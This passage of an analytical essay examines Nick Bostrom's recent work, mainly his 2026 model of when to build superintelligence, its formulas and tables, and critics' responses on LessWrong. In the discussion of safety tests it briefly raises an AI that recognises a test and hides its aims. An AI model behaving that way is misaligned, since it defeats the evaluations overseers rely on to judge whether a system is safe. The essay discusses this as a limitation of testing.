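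If the two sides instead fought over everything with an even chance of winning, each could expect only about half of what it wanted, so both would do better by agreeing to the split. The argument works only if human desires are fairly easy to satisfy, which is doubtful for people who want the largest yacht. Someone would also have to make the stronger side keep the agreement.

Bostrom and Shulman present their claims as tentative. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises their propositions as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, because they adapt human rights to minds that may be very different from ours. In a reply there, someone writing as one of the paper's authors calls it "the wreckage of an abandoned book project".

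In the second paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that people may have moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligence that becomes a good "cosmic citizen". The "cosmic host" is whatever being or beings have the most influence at the largest scale. They might be advanced alien civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. Its members might have norms of cooperation, and a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what those norms require.

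*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea needs better support for its assumptions about the motives and reasoning of aliens and advanced AI. Nobody knows what the norms are, or whether there are any. But some of Bostrom's practical advice does not depend on them. He favours AI that is cooperative and has goals that limited resources can satisfy, just as most people would choose one galaxy for certain over a 1% chance of a hundred. Such an AI would also have less reason to fight humans for resources.

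In the third paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) considers who should own AGI. He proposes that one or more companies develop it under government rules and let people and governments all over the world buy shares. He argues that this arrangement, though "very imperfect", would be more inclusive and practical than the main alternatives, especially if AGI is near. Those alternatives include a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and a new international laboratory. Foreign rivals could share in the profits, so they would have less reason to race or commit sabotage. The host government could still block unsafe products, but would promise not to seize the company.

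Bostrom supports the claim about inclusion with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so if each of them had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. By this measure, open investment would be slightly less unequal than a national project.

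Another measure, the share held by the top 1% of humanity, gives the opposite result. In the national project, 4.2% of humanity would share everything equally, so no 1% could hold more than about 24%. The richest 1% already own almost half of the world's wealth, and stocks are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. Bostrom doubts that Americans would have equal stakes in a national project, and notes that governments could tax the companies' profits and spend the money on people who own no shares. Open investment would certainly spread ownership over more countries, but it is less clear whether it would spread ownership over more people in a way that matters to the poor.

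One commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objected that the plan would make a huge windfall seem legitimate for founders and early investors, who in the commenter's view had increased the risk of extinction. A reply suggested higher tax brackets for the largest gains, and argued that requiring approval from both the company and the government would provide a check that a purely governmental project lacks. The plan also depends on the government keeping its promise just when the company becomes most valuable. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo" and said he was offering it for comparison, without very high conviction.

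### Whether these questions can wait

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that a group choosing humanity's future might be swayed by something as random as its members' "current level of neurotransmitters". He hopes *Deep Utopia* will offer useful concepts and encourage generosity, playfulness and an open mind.

The opposing view is that such questions can wait for a long period of reflection, and Bostrom agrees with much of it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that people avoid making too many permanent choices early, allow time for careful reflection and let the long-term future depend on the result. Bostrom's ownership paper leaves most of the design of government after AGI to later decision-makers, who may have superintelligent advisers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a rival arrangement, but also tries to avoid locking in major decisions.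 All three proposals leave most decisions for later, so the main question is whether people will still be free to make them.

They might lose that freedom in several ways. A person could alter her own motives and no longer want to change them back. A government could use the same technology to make its citizens loyal. Bostrom and Shulman also describe AIs that could enforce a treaty or constitution indefinitely, because exact copies of a committed mind would never lose their commitment. Such AIs could protect minority rights or keep a tyrant's rules in force. Bostrom adds in the cosmic host paper that some process already under way might later turn out to have been a permanent lock-in. This is a reason for caution, but it does not identify which current process, if any, is dangerous.

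People would still need to prepare even if AI could advise them. They would have to know that the adviser was honest, which may require solving alignment, and Bostrom and Shulman point out that it might be hard to convince the public even if the AI were trustworthy. On ethics and religion, groups that disliked the AI's conclusions might demand one built to agree with them. They might accept a neutral process before anyone knows what it will conclude, though, since each group expects the truth to support its views. So there is good reason to agree early on how to decide, even if the decisions come much later.

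Preparing early could also do harm. If a powerful group reads one book before it decides, that book's blind spots could become permanent. Hanson's complaint about whose values *Deep Utopia* describes therefore has practical as well as literary importance. Bostrom's refusal to recommend a particular utopia reduces this danger, and so would a wider range of authors.

How long each of Bostrom's questions can wait depends on what might settle it early.

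| Question | What could settle it early | Can most of the work wait? |
|---|---|---|
| What people would do all day | Very little, if they stay free to change their minds | Yes |
| What cosmic norms require | Building a superintelligence that would ignore them | Mostly |
| How to treat digital minds | Habits and laws that form around today's AI systems | No |
| Who should own AGI | The shares and laws in place when it arrives | No |
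| Which changes to their own minds people should make | Changes that remove the wish to undo them | No |

On his website, Bostrom writes that it is "becoming urgent" to work out terms for living with AIs that have moral status. Bostrom and Shulman argue for beginning before governments are ready to act, because political interest may arise suddenly after a breakthrough and be shaped by whatever theories people hold at the time. They did not expect regulation until AI came close to a human-like personal assistant, and AI is now much closer to that than when they wrote.

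The discussion of pleasure is arguably the most urgent part of *Deep Utopia*, because engineered bliss might be among the first things that people with this technology try. People who had made themselves perfectly content might never again want to ask whether anything was missing. Bostrom and Shulman hope that early work will encourage society to use AI to improve its deliberation before anyone rushes into bliss.

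## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to build superintelligence

*Deep Utopia* assumes that superintelligence has already turned out well. In his 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how much risk people should accept to reach that outcome, and how long they should wait for the risk to fall. He counts only the interests of people alive today. On that basis, building superintelligence can be worth it even if it is quite likely to kill everyone.

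Bostrom wrote the paper partly because he was "irked" by people who say that anyone who builds AI is going to kill them and their children, as he told Steven Levy of WIRED in May 2026 (*Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*). His answer is that everyone alive will die anyway if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe.

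### Whose interests count

On a *person-affecting view*, people judge a choice by how it affects people who already exist, while on an *impersonal view* they judge it by all the value it leads to, including the lives of people not yet born. Suppose everyone alive today lived happily to old age but nobody had any more children. On the impersonal view this would be a catastrophe, because no later generations would exist. On the person-affecting view it would be bad only to the extent that it harmed or saddened people already alive.

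Bostrom uses only the person-affecting view in the paper. He had planned a second analysis from the impersonal view. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, he wrote that he had set this analysis aside for length and might never do it. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens, simulations and digital minds with moral status, although he considers them important. He told Levy that the paper "looks at only one aspect" of the question. The dates he calculates are therefore not his all-things-considered view of when humanity should build superintelligence.

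### Now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, they have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average and mostly die of things like accidents.

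If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. This is more than the 40 years they would have without it if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Bostrom's general condition for launching is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. If the risk is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the risk, so a life expectancy of 40 years means m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%. The weights q₀ and q₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If success added only 20 years but made life twice as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%. If it made life ten times as good, the limit would be 93%.

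The model's risk limits are easy to misread. A LessWrong commenter noticed that, according to a footnote, the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% very long lives, which most people would find monstrous, would then score the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", because the simple model shows only when average life expectancy goes up. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match.

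### Waiting for safer AI

People could also delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction, g, each year. If it starts at p₀, it is p₀e<sup>−rt</sup> after t years, where r = −ln(1 − g). The average number of years people can expect to live is then:

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m₀t</sup>) / m₀ + e<sup>−m₀t</sup> × (1 − p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>) / m₁

The first term is the time people expect to live before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years they would gain from a successful launch, multiplied by the chance that they live to see it and the chance that it succeeds. Bostrom finds the value of t that makes the total largest:

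best wait = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

If this comes out at zero or less, people should launch immediately.

The formula balances the reduction in risk from waiting another year against the deaths during that year. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and a launch at the start of it would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so the expected loss from waiting is also two points. The best wait is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year removes five points of risk, and the expected loss is little more than one point. The best wait is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%.

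Bostrom gives the best wait for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
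| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If safety hardly improves, people who wait are likely to die before the odds get much better. If it improves very quickly, a year or two removes nearly all the danger, and there is no reason to wait longer. A long wait is best when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes many years. But if the risk is 99% and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

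However, the model exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. If 170,000 people die every day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Bostrom's constant yearly risk of 2.5% gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the early years, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With a yearly death rate of 0.75%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. This is a good reason to follow Bostrom's advice not to fixate on his exact numbers, especially where he finds that people should launch immediately.

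### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about years in the distant future, life after superintelligence may be better as well as longer, and an extra year may matter less to someone who already expects to live a thousand. The table adds these one at a time.

| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
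|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life also twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Extra years also worth less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting makes a large difference because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At 3% a year, they are worth about as much as 33 years lived now, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. In the choice between now and never, the highest risk worth taking is 97% if a year of life centuries from now counts as much as a year now, but about 44% at this discount rate.

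If life after the launch is much better, a higher discount rate can shorten the best wait, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after the launch is no better than now. If life is twice as good, the wait shortens from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

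For the last row, Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics, which implies that doubling the total value of someone's remaining years makes them only about 67% better off. Such a person would risk immediate death for that doubling only if they had at least a 60% chance of getting it. Many people would want much better odds, and Bostrom does not model anyone that cautious.

Even with this caution, the risk at launch is high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still 21%. If it halves each year, people should wait until it is about 4%. When safety improves steadily, the risk people should accept depends mostly on how fast it improves, and much less on how dangerous AI was at the start.

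### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

The model as described so far allows a launch at any time, but nobody has yet built full AGI. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up when somebody does, because researchers will be able to study the real system in confinement and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year until AGI exists. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for just under four months and 25% a year for the following year. After that, the rate returns to 5% or 10% a year for five years, then slows to 2%.

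Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and it falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best pause once AGI arrives is then 1.3 years, during which the risk falls from about 39% to about 20%. The best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20% and five years if it starts at 95%.

The best pause is often 1.3 years because Bostrom assumed that fast progress would last exactly that long. He expects a slowdown because researchers will probably solve the easiest problems first, which is plausible. But he has no data on how long the fast period would last, and assuming five years would produce a much longer pause in the same model.

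If people could also choose when AGI arrives, it would often be best to build it quickly. In the example with a 50% risk, they would build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. They would skip five years of slow safety progress and reach the fast progress sooner. Bostrom therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning people should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully.

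One commenter compared this to speeding towards a cliff and turning at the last second. The advice is good only if people who have hurried can still stop. Bostrom thinks close competition would make it hard for a leading developer to pause alone, but that rivals might still cooperate. If American and Chinese projects were level, for example, both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. If no such agreement is possible, people who hurry through the slow period may not get to use the fast one.

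Bostrom also considers safety tests, which would let people decide when to launch as they learn more instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people can launch sooner when the results are good. He assumes that more dangerous systems fail the tests more often, which might not be true of an AI that recognises a test and hides its aims. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

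### The old, the sick and the poor

The best date varies from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. People whose lives are hard also have less to lose and more to gain from a gamble on a much better world. Other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should therefore want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable.

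Many ethicists give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this generally favours an earlier launch, but the effect depends on who counts as badly off. The best date moves earlier if the extra weight goes to old people because they have few years left, and later if it goes to young people because they have lived for only a short time.

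Bostrom rejects the idea that people are worse off just because they have lived fewer years. He imagines a single dose of a treatment that could save either a 10-year-old or a 20-year-old, both of whom will otherwise die at 30. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it. He prefers to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, where today's children can expect longer lives than most older people, this again favours an earlier launch. He is less sure about poor countries, where many children die young.

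The best date to build superintelligence would be much later under what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond it is not much better. The old would then have little to gain, and the young could lose the normal lifespan they expect. Bostrom thinks people hold this view mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

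The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living. But it also suggests that many of them already find life nearly as good as it would be in excellent health, which makes it harder to justify the models in which life becomes two or ten times as good. For that to happen, superintelligence would have to improve their lives in many ways besides health.

### If medicine ends ageing first

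People age and die while they wait for superintelligence, so Bostrom would favour more patience if ordinary medicine greatly slowed ageing. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because no more people would die during that wait than now die in under 10 years.

He also calculates the best pause if the yearly risk of dying fell to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI existed. With AGI five years away and a 50% starting risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With an 80% starting risk and people discounting the future by only 1.5% a year, it is 22 years. But AI could make the world more dangerous before anyone launches superintelligence, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and that would be a reason to shorten the pause.

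One commenter complained that Bostrom modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated the chance that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. The criticism is fair, because he accepts that such a breakthrough could make the best launch date considerably later. Bostrom replied, without giving a number, that progress on ageing had been slow so far. He thought AI might speed it up before anyone built full superintelligence, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early.

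Others asked about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it worked, people who died during a delay might still benefit from superintelligence. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but noted that very few people use them. He agreed that progress on either cryonics or ageing would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting. He wrote that if people could become safe both individually and as a civilisation, much slower and more cautious AI development would be better even on the person-affecting view.

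### How much depends on living for 1,400 years

Several readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it partly was. He said he had chosen it to show that life expectancy rises even if AI is very risky, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. The waits below, calculated by putting other lifespans into his formulas, show how much the wait depends on this choice. They assume a risk that falls by a tenth each year and no discounting.

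| Life expectancy after success | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait, 20% initial risk | Best wait, 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 5.2 years | 13.9 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 2.5 years | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Unlimited | 100% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

Once a successful launch is worth far more than an ordinary life, making it more valuable still hardly changes the best launch date, because people mainly want to maximise their chance of living to see one. The difference between a life expectancy of 60 and 200 years after launch matters much more. A commenter was therefore wrong, even in this simple model, to claim that a life expectancy of a million or a billion years would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. The paper's case for haste requires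 superintelligence to do far more than cure a few diseases, but people would not have to live for 1,400 years.

It also depends on nearly everyone receiving the treatment. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received it. Average life expectancy would barely change, and hardly any risk would be worth taking. Bostrom does not model this outcome, and his paper leaves out the question of who would profit most from AGI.

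Another commenter pointed out that some outcomes would be worse than death. People who control a superintelligence might use it to enslave everyone else forever. If there were a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the highest risk of death worth taking in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 77%. That is still high, but people who fear permanent tyranny more than death would get a much lower figure.

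### Humanity's survival beyond our own

The harshest critics objected to the person-affecting view itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it a "sociopathic" basis for public decisions. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Other commenters replied that the view is not selfish, since it counts everyone alive, and that some people who devote their lives to helping others sincerely hold it.

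Bostrom answered that he was not defending the view as correct, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible morality and that it was worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared only about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted this but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily.

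A commenter who rebuilt Bostrom's model found that even a little concern for the future changes its results. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their remaining life expectancy would be 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. This is strong evidence that the case for haste depends on ignoring future generations, since people who would make this sacrifice still care mostly about themselves and others alive now.

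Concern for the future can also matter on a person-affecting view, if that view counts what existing people want as well as how long and how well they live. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out many ordinary preferences, such as wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replied that some of these may cancel out, since people who want their grandchildren to grow up have a reason to wait, while people who want to save their parents have a reason to hurry. But he agreed that he had not analysed the wish for the world not to end, and it is hard to see what would cancel it.

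### Consent and haste

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doubts that most people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables. He thinks they would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to override them because a calculation shows they would benefit. Unlike a patient who can refuse dangerous surgery, people who do not want superintelligence would face its risks anyway. Haggstrom thinks developers should not build it without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

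Bostrom did not discuss consent in the paper. He told Kulveit that people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as a patient may want to understand the odds before agreeing to an operation. He also expected the real decision to come from a process neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. His reply defends the calculation, but it also gives people a reason to ask for a better process before they use the calculation to justify a launch.

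Haggstrom was most worried about how powerful people would use the paper. He accused Bostrom of preparing an excuse, since Bostrom could always say that the reckless conclusions followed from the person-affecting view and were not his own. Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper in support of a vague sense that faster is better. Bostrom admitted this was plausible, but said he was not good at keeping to a message and that trying harder to do so might spoil whatever value his work had.

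In his conclusion, Bostrom writes that surgery is the right comparison for developing superintelligence, but he doesn't add that this holds only if the interests of people alive today are all that matters. In the copy on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if someone develops superintelligence reasonably soon. The LessWrong copy has "becomes plausible" instead, which fits his evidence better.

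Of all the paper's readers, Haggstrom worried most about Dario Amodei of Anthropic, because he thought it might encourage Amodei to race ahead. Later in 2026, Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, though he still opposed a pause. This is some evidence against Haggstrom's fear, but nobody can tell what Amodei would have written if Bostrom had published the impersonal analysis first.

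## Whether Bostrom changed his mind or only his subject

In 2014 Bostrom was the best-known person warning about superintelligence, and in 2026 he published calculations that often favour building it fairly soon. This shift, which many reports describe as a change of mind, could reflect a change in how likely he thinks disaster is, in what he values or in what he chooses to work on. Each is a separate question, because he could have taken up a new subject while worrying as much as ever about the old one. He could also recommend something different because he has started to count different benefits, without thinking the danger has shrunk.

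Bostrom told Ough that nothing fundamental has changed. People often misremember what they used to think, so his earlier writing is better evidence than his recollection.

### How likely he thinks disaster is

Bostrom has seldom given numerical estimates, and the few that exist are hard to compare. Khatchadourian noted in the 2015 New Yorker profile that Bostrom "rarely makes concrete predictions".

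| Date | Estimate | Dangers covered | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | At least 25%, perhaps much more | All existential risks | His paper "Existential Risks" |
| About 2014 | Below 50% | AI | One person's memory of a lecture |
| About 2014 | Below 20% | AI | Another person's impression |
| 2024 | Higher than before, with no number | AI and other dangers together | A listener's paraphrase of an interview |
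| 2026 | None | AI | His paper on timing, which tries many values |

The estimates from 2014 and 2024 come from people discussing Bostrom on LessWrong, so they may be wrong. Even if they are right, they do not show a trend, because some cover AI alone and others cover everything that might destroy humanity. According to the listener, Bostrom told the podcaster Liv Boeree in the 2024 interview that his estimate had gone up, at least when he included dangers other than AI. This is weak evidence that he has become more worried, and there is no evidence that he has become less worried.

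Bostrom's statements without numbers also suggest that he still thinks AI is dangerous. In 2019 he called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change, according to Al-Sibai's *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (2025). In the 2026 paper, he writes of "unprecedented risks from AI itself". Even Haggstrom, who found the paper's conclusions abhorrent, thought Bostrom still believed that premature superintelligence could well cause human extinction. Haggstrom would have had good reason to point out a change of view if he had seen one.

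Bostrom has changed his mind about how superintelligence might arrive. In 2003 he wrote that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "a matter of days rather than years". In November 2023 he still expected a faster transition than most people did, according to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. By the time he spoke to Boeree, he found slow and medium-speed transitions more credible than before, and he expected superintelligence somewhat sooner. He concedes in a footnote to the 2026 paper that there may be no single moment of launch.

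A slower transition gives people more chances to notice and correct mistakes, but an earlier one leaves them less time to prepare. If these effects roughly cancel out, Bostrom could have revised his forecasts a good deal and still feel that his overall view of the danger was the same.

The main evidence that Bostrom really changed his mind is his "Yeah" in 2023, when Florence Read asked whether he regretted his focus on risk. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he began five other answers with "Yeah" or "Yes" in the same stretch of the transcript in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. One of them was his answer to Read's suggestion that "the doomerist work is done", and he went on to say that some people still dismissed the risks and that there should be more concern. Mowshowitz took him to regret having talked only about risk, without mentioning that people might become too cautious. This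 seems the most natural reading, and Bostrom could regret how he presented the danger without thinking it any smaller.

### What he values

His moral reasoning seems to have changed more. In the last sentence of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes reducing existential risk as "our principal moral priority (at least from an impersonal and secular perspective)". The 2026 paper counts only the interests of people already alive. If he had given up the impersonal view for the person-affecting one, that would be a larger change than revising a probability.

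But he had worked out what both views imply long before, in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). He began with the impersonal view. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and that computers built around each star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. If simulating a person takes about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, the supercluster could support 10<sup>38</sup> people at a time. Every century of delay in settling it would then lose about 10<sup>38</sup> lives, or 10<sup>29</sup> a second. Even if only biological humans counted, with ten billion around each star, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives.

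Bostrom concluded that a standard utilitarian should always put safety before speed, although this argument seems to favour extreme haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he wrote that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

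In the paper's last section, Bostrom considered the person-affecting view. He estimated that sudden extinction would deprive each of the six billion people then alive of about 40 years of life, the same figure he uses in 2026. If none of them could live long enough to enjoy an advanced civilisation, preventing extinction would be one very important cause among several. But he thought it overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance that some of them would live that long, and those who did might have billions of subjective years of life. He concluded that someone with a person-affecting view should emphasise speed, and would have to "balance the risk of people dying of old age" against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

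Bostrom had thus already described the trade-off at the centre of the 2026 model in 2003, including the point that concern for existing people favours speed. The 2026 model adds the formulas, the discount rates and the advice about pausing. The bracketed words in the book's last sentence also show that he had not wholly committed himself to the impersonal view in 2014.

The change is in how much space each view gets. In 2003 the impersonal view took up most of a six-page paper and gave it its title. The 2026 paper is entirely about existing people, and Bostrom may never write the impersonal analysis he had planned.

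The omission greatly changes the result. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the person-affecting formula gives a best wait of 9.4 years. If instead all future lives count, humanity could last a billion years and AI is the only existential danger, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future and the best wait is about 170 years. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the best wait would still be about 38 years. Bostrom could have included a rough version of this calculation in a paragraph or two.

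Bostrom defended his choice on LessWrong. He pointed out that his earlier papers had also explored a single moral view, and asked Habryka whether they deserved the same criticism. He said the person-affecting view might be one "caucus" in a moral parliament, a metaphor for dividing influence among moral theories when nobody is sure which is right. Habryka replied that the earlier papers had argued for their moral assumptions, at least in part, while the new one simply adopted its own. Habryka was fairly confident that Bostrom wanted the person-affecting view to play a major role in humanity's decisions, and offered to bet another commenter on it.

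Habryka may well win that bet, but winning it would not prove that Bostrom had changed his mind, because Bostrom already took the view seriously in 2003. Only Bostrom knows how much weight he gives it now. If he gives it much more than he used to, he has changed his values in a way that matters a great deal for policy, even though he has held both views in some form for over twenty years.

### What he chooses to work on

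Bostrom's subject has changed, though less suddenly than the titles of his two best-known books suggest. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. According to Ough, he began writing about existential risks a few years later and described them as dangers that might interfere with humanity's rise to a transhuman future. He studied the risks because they threatened the benefits he hoped that future would bring.

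Bostrom listed the benefits at some length in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A superintelligence could end disease, poverty and unnecessary suffering, and could stop ageing or let people upload their minds. People might devote their lives to "joyful game-playing", personal growth and one another. He thought the benefits might be so vast that even a tiny share would guarantee someone a very long and very good life, an idea he later used in work with Shulman on sharing the world with digital minds.

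In the same paper, Bostrom warned of a "false utopia", a state that might look desirable now but in which people had irreversibly lost things essential to their flourishing. He included this among the ways superintelligence could go wrong, alongside a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips. In much of *Deep Utopia*, he tries to work out what those essential things are.

He returned to the benefits in 2008 with "Letter from Utopia", in which a possible future self describes a life of far greater joy and understanding and begs the reader to help bring it about by conquering death, expanding the mind and raising wellbeing. That year he also published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the collection he edited with Ćirković. He was right when he told Boeree that he had always written about both sides, although for about a decade after 2014 the public mostly heard about the dangers.

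*Superintelligence* itself ends by looking ahead to good outcomes. In the last sentence, Bostrom calls the book's vision of the future "relatively amorphous and negatively defined", meaning that it said more about what to avoid than what to aim for. He also hopes for a "compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". A reader in 2014 could have guessed that he would later try to describe that use in more detail.

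His advice on when to build superintelligence has varied more than his list of its benefits. In 2003 he wanted it built "with great care, as soon as possible". In an old question-and-answer session that *Bostrom Goes Unheard* cites, he answered "not any time soon" when asked whether people should build it, though he endorsed building it once they knew how to do so safely. In 2026 he wrote that people alive today can expect to live longer if somebody develops it "reasonably soon".

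The wording of his earliest advice is therefore closest to that of his latest, but the reasons differ. In 2003 he wanted superintelligence early because it could protect humanity from other technologies, and in 2026 because people are dying while they wait. Bostrom's website calls the 2003 paper "Some cursory notes; not very in-depth" and describes only its argument for solving alignment first. One sentence in it about speed is weak evidence that his view has stayed the same.

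"Not any time soon" is hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper. People still don't know how to build superintelligence safely, yet in many of its scenarios the paper recommends launching it when the chance of killing everyone is about 20%. If that is now Bostrom's considered advice, he has changed his mind about something important. He says it is only what follows from one moral view, and nobody can check whether he has changed his mind until he publishes his conclusions about the others.

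### Other explanations for the change

Bostrom says he turned to the benefits of superintelligence because AI risk is no longer as neglected as it once was. Other explanations are possible, and some have more evidence than others.

Greater freedom to write about strange or less respectable subjects after leaving Oxford cannot explain why Bostrom turned to utopia. *Deep Utopia* came out 20 days before the Future of Humanity Institute closed, after about six years of work. He had also written about paperclip machines, intergalactic settlement and letters from the future while at Oxford. Ough reports that researchers at the Institute did not have to teach and faced less and less pressure to publish in traditional ways. Bostrom's independence may still have affected the tone of the 2026 paper.

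A change in the people he was arguing with explains more. He told Fitch that one of his aims in 2014 was to draw attention to a danger that most people ignored. The 2026 paper opens with Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom responds to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

The joke in the footnote shows how impatient he had become with people he considers too pessimistic. It also suggests that he writes against whichever mistake seems most common or most dangerous at the time. Someone who does this will emphasise risks to people who overlook them and benefits to people who want a ban, even if his own beliefs stay the same. This explanation fits his stated reason, but if it is right, his work is a poorer guide to his overall opinion, because each piece gives only the side he thinks his readers are missing.

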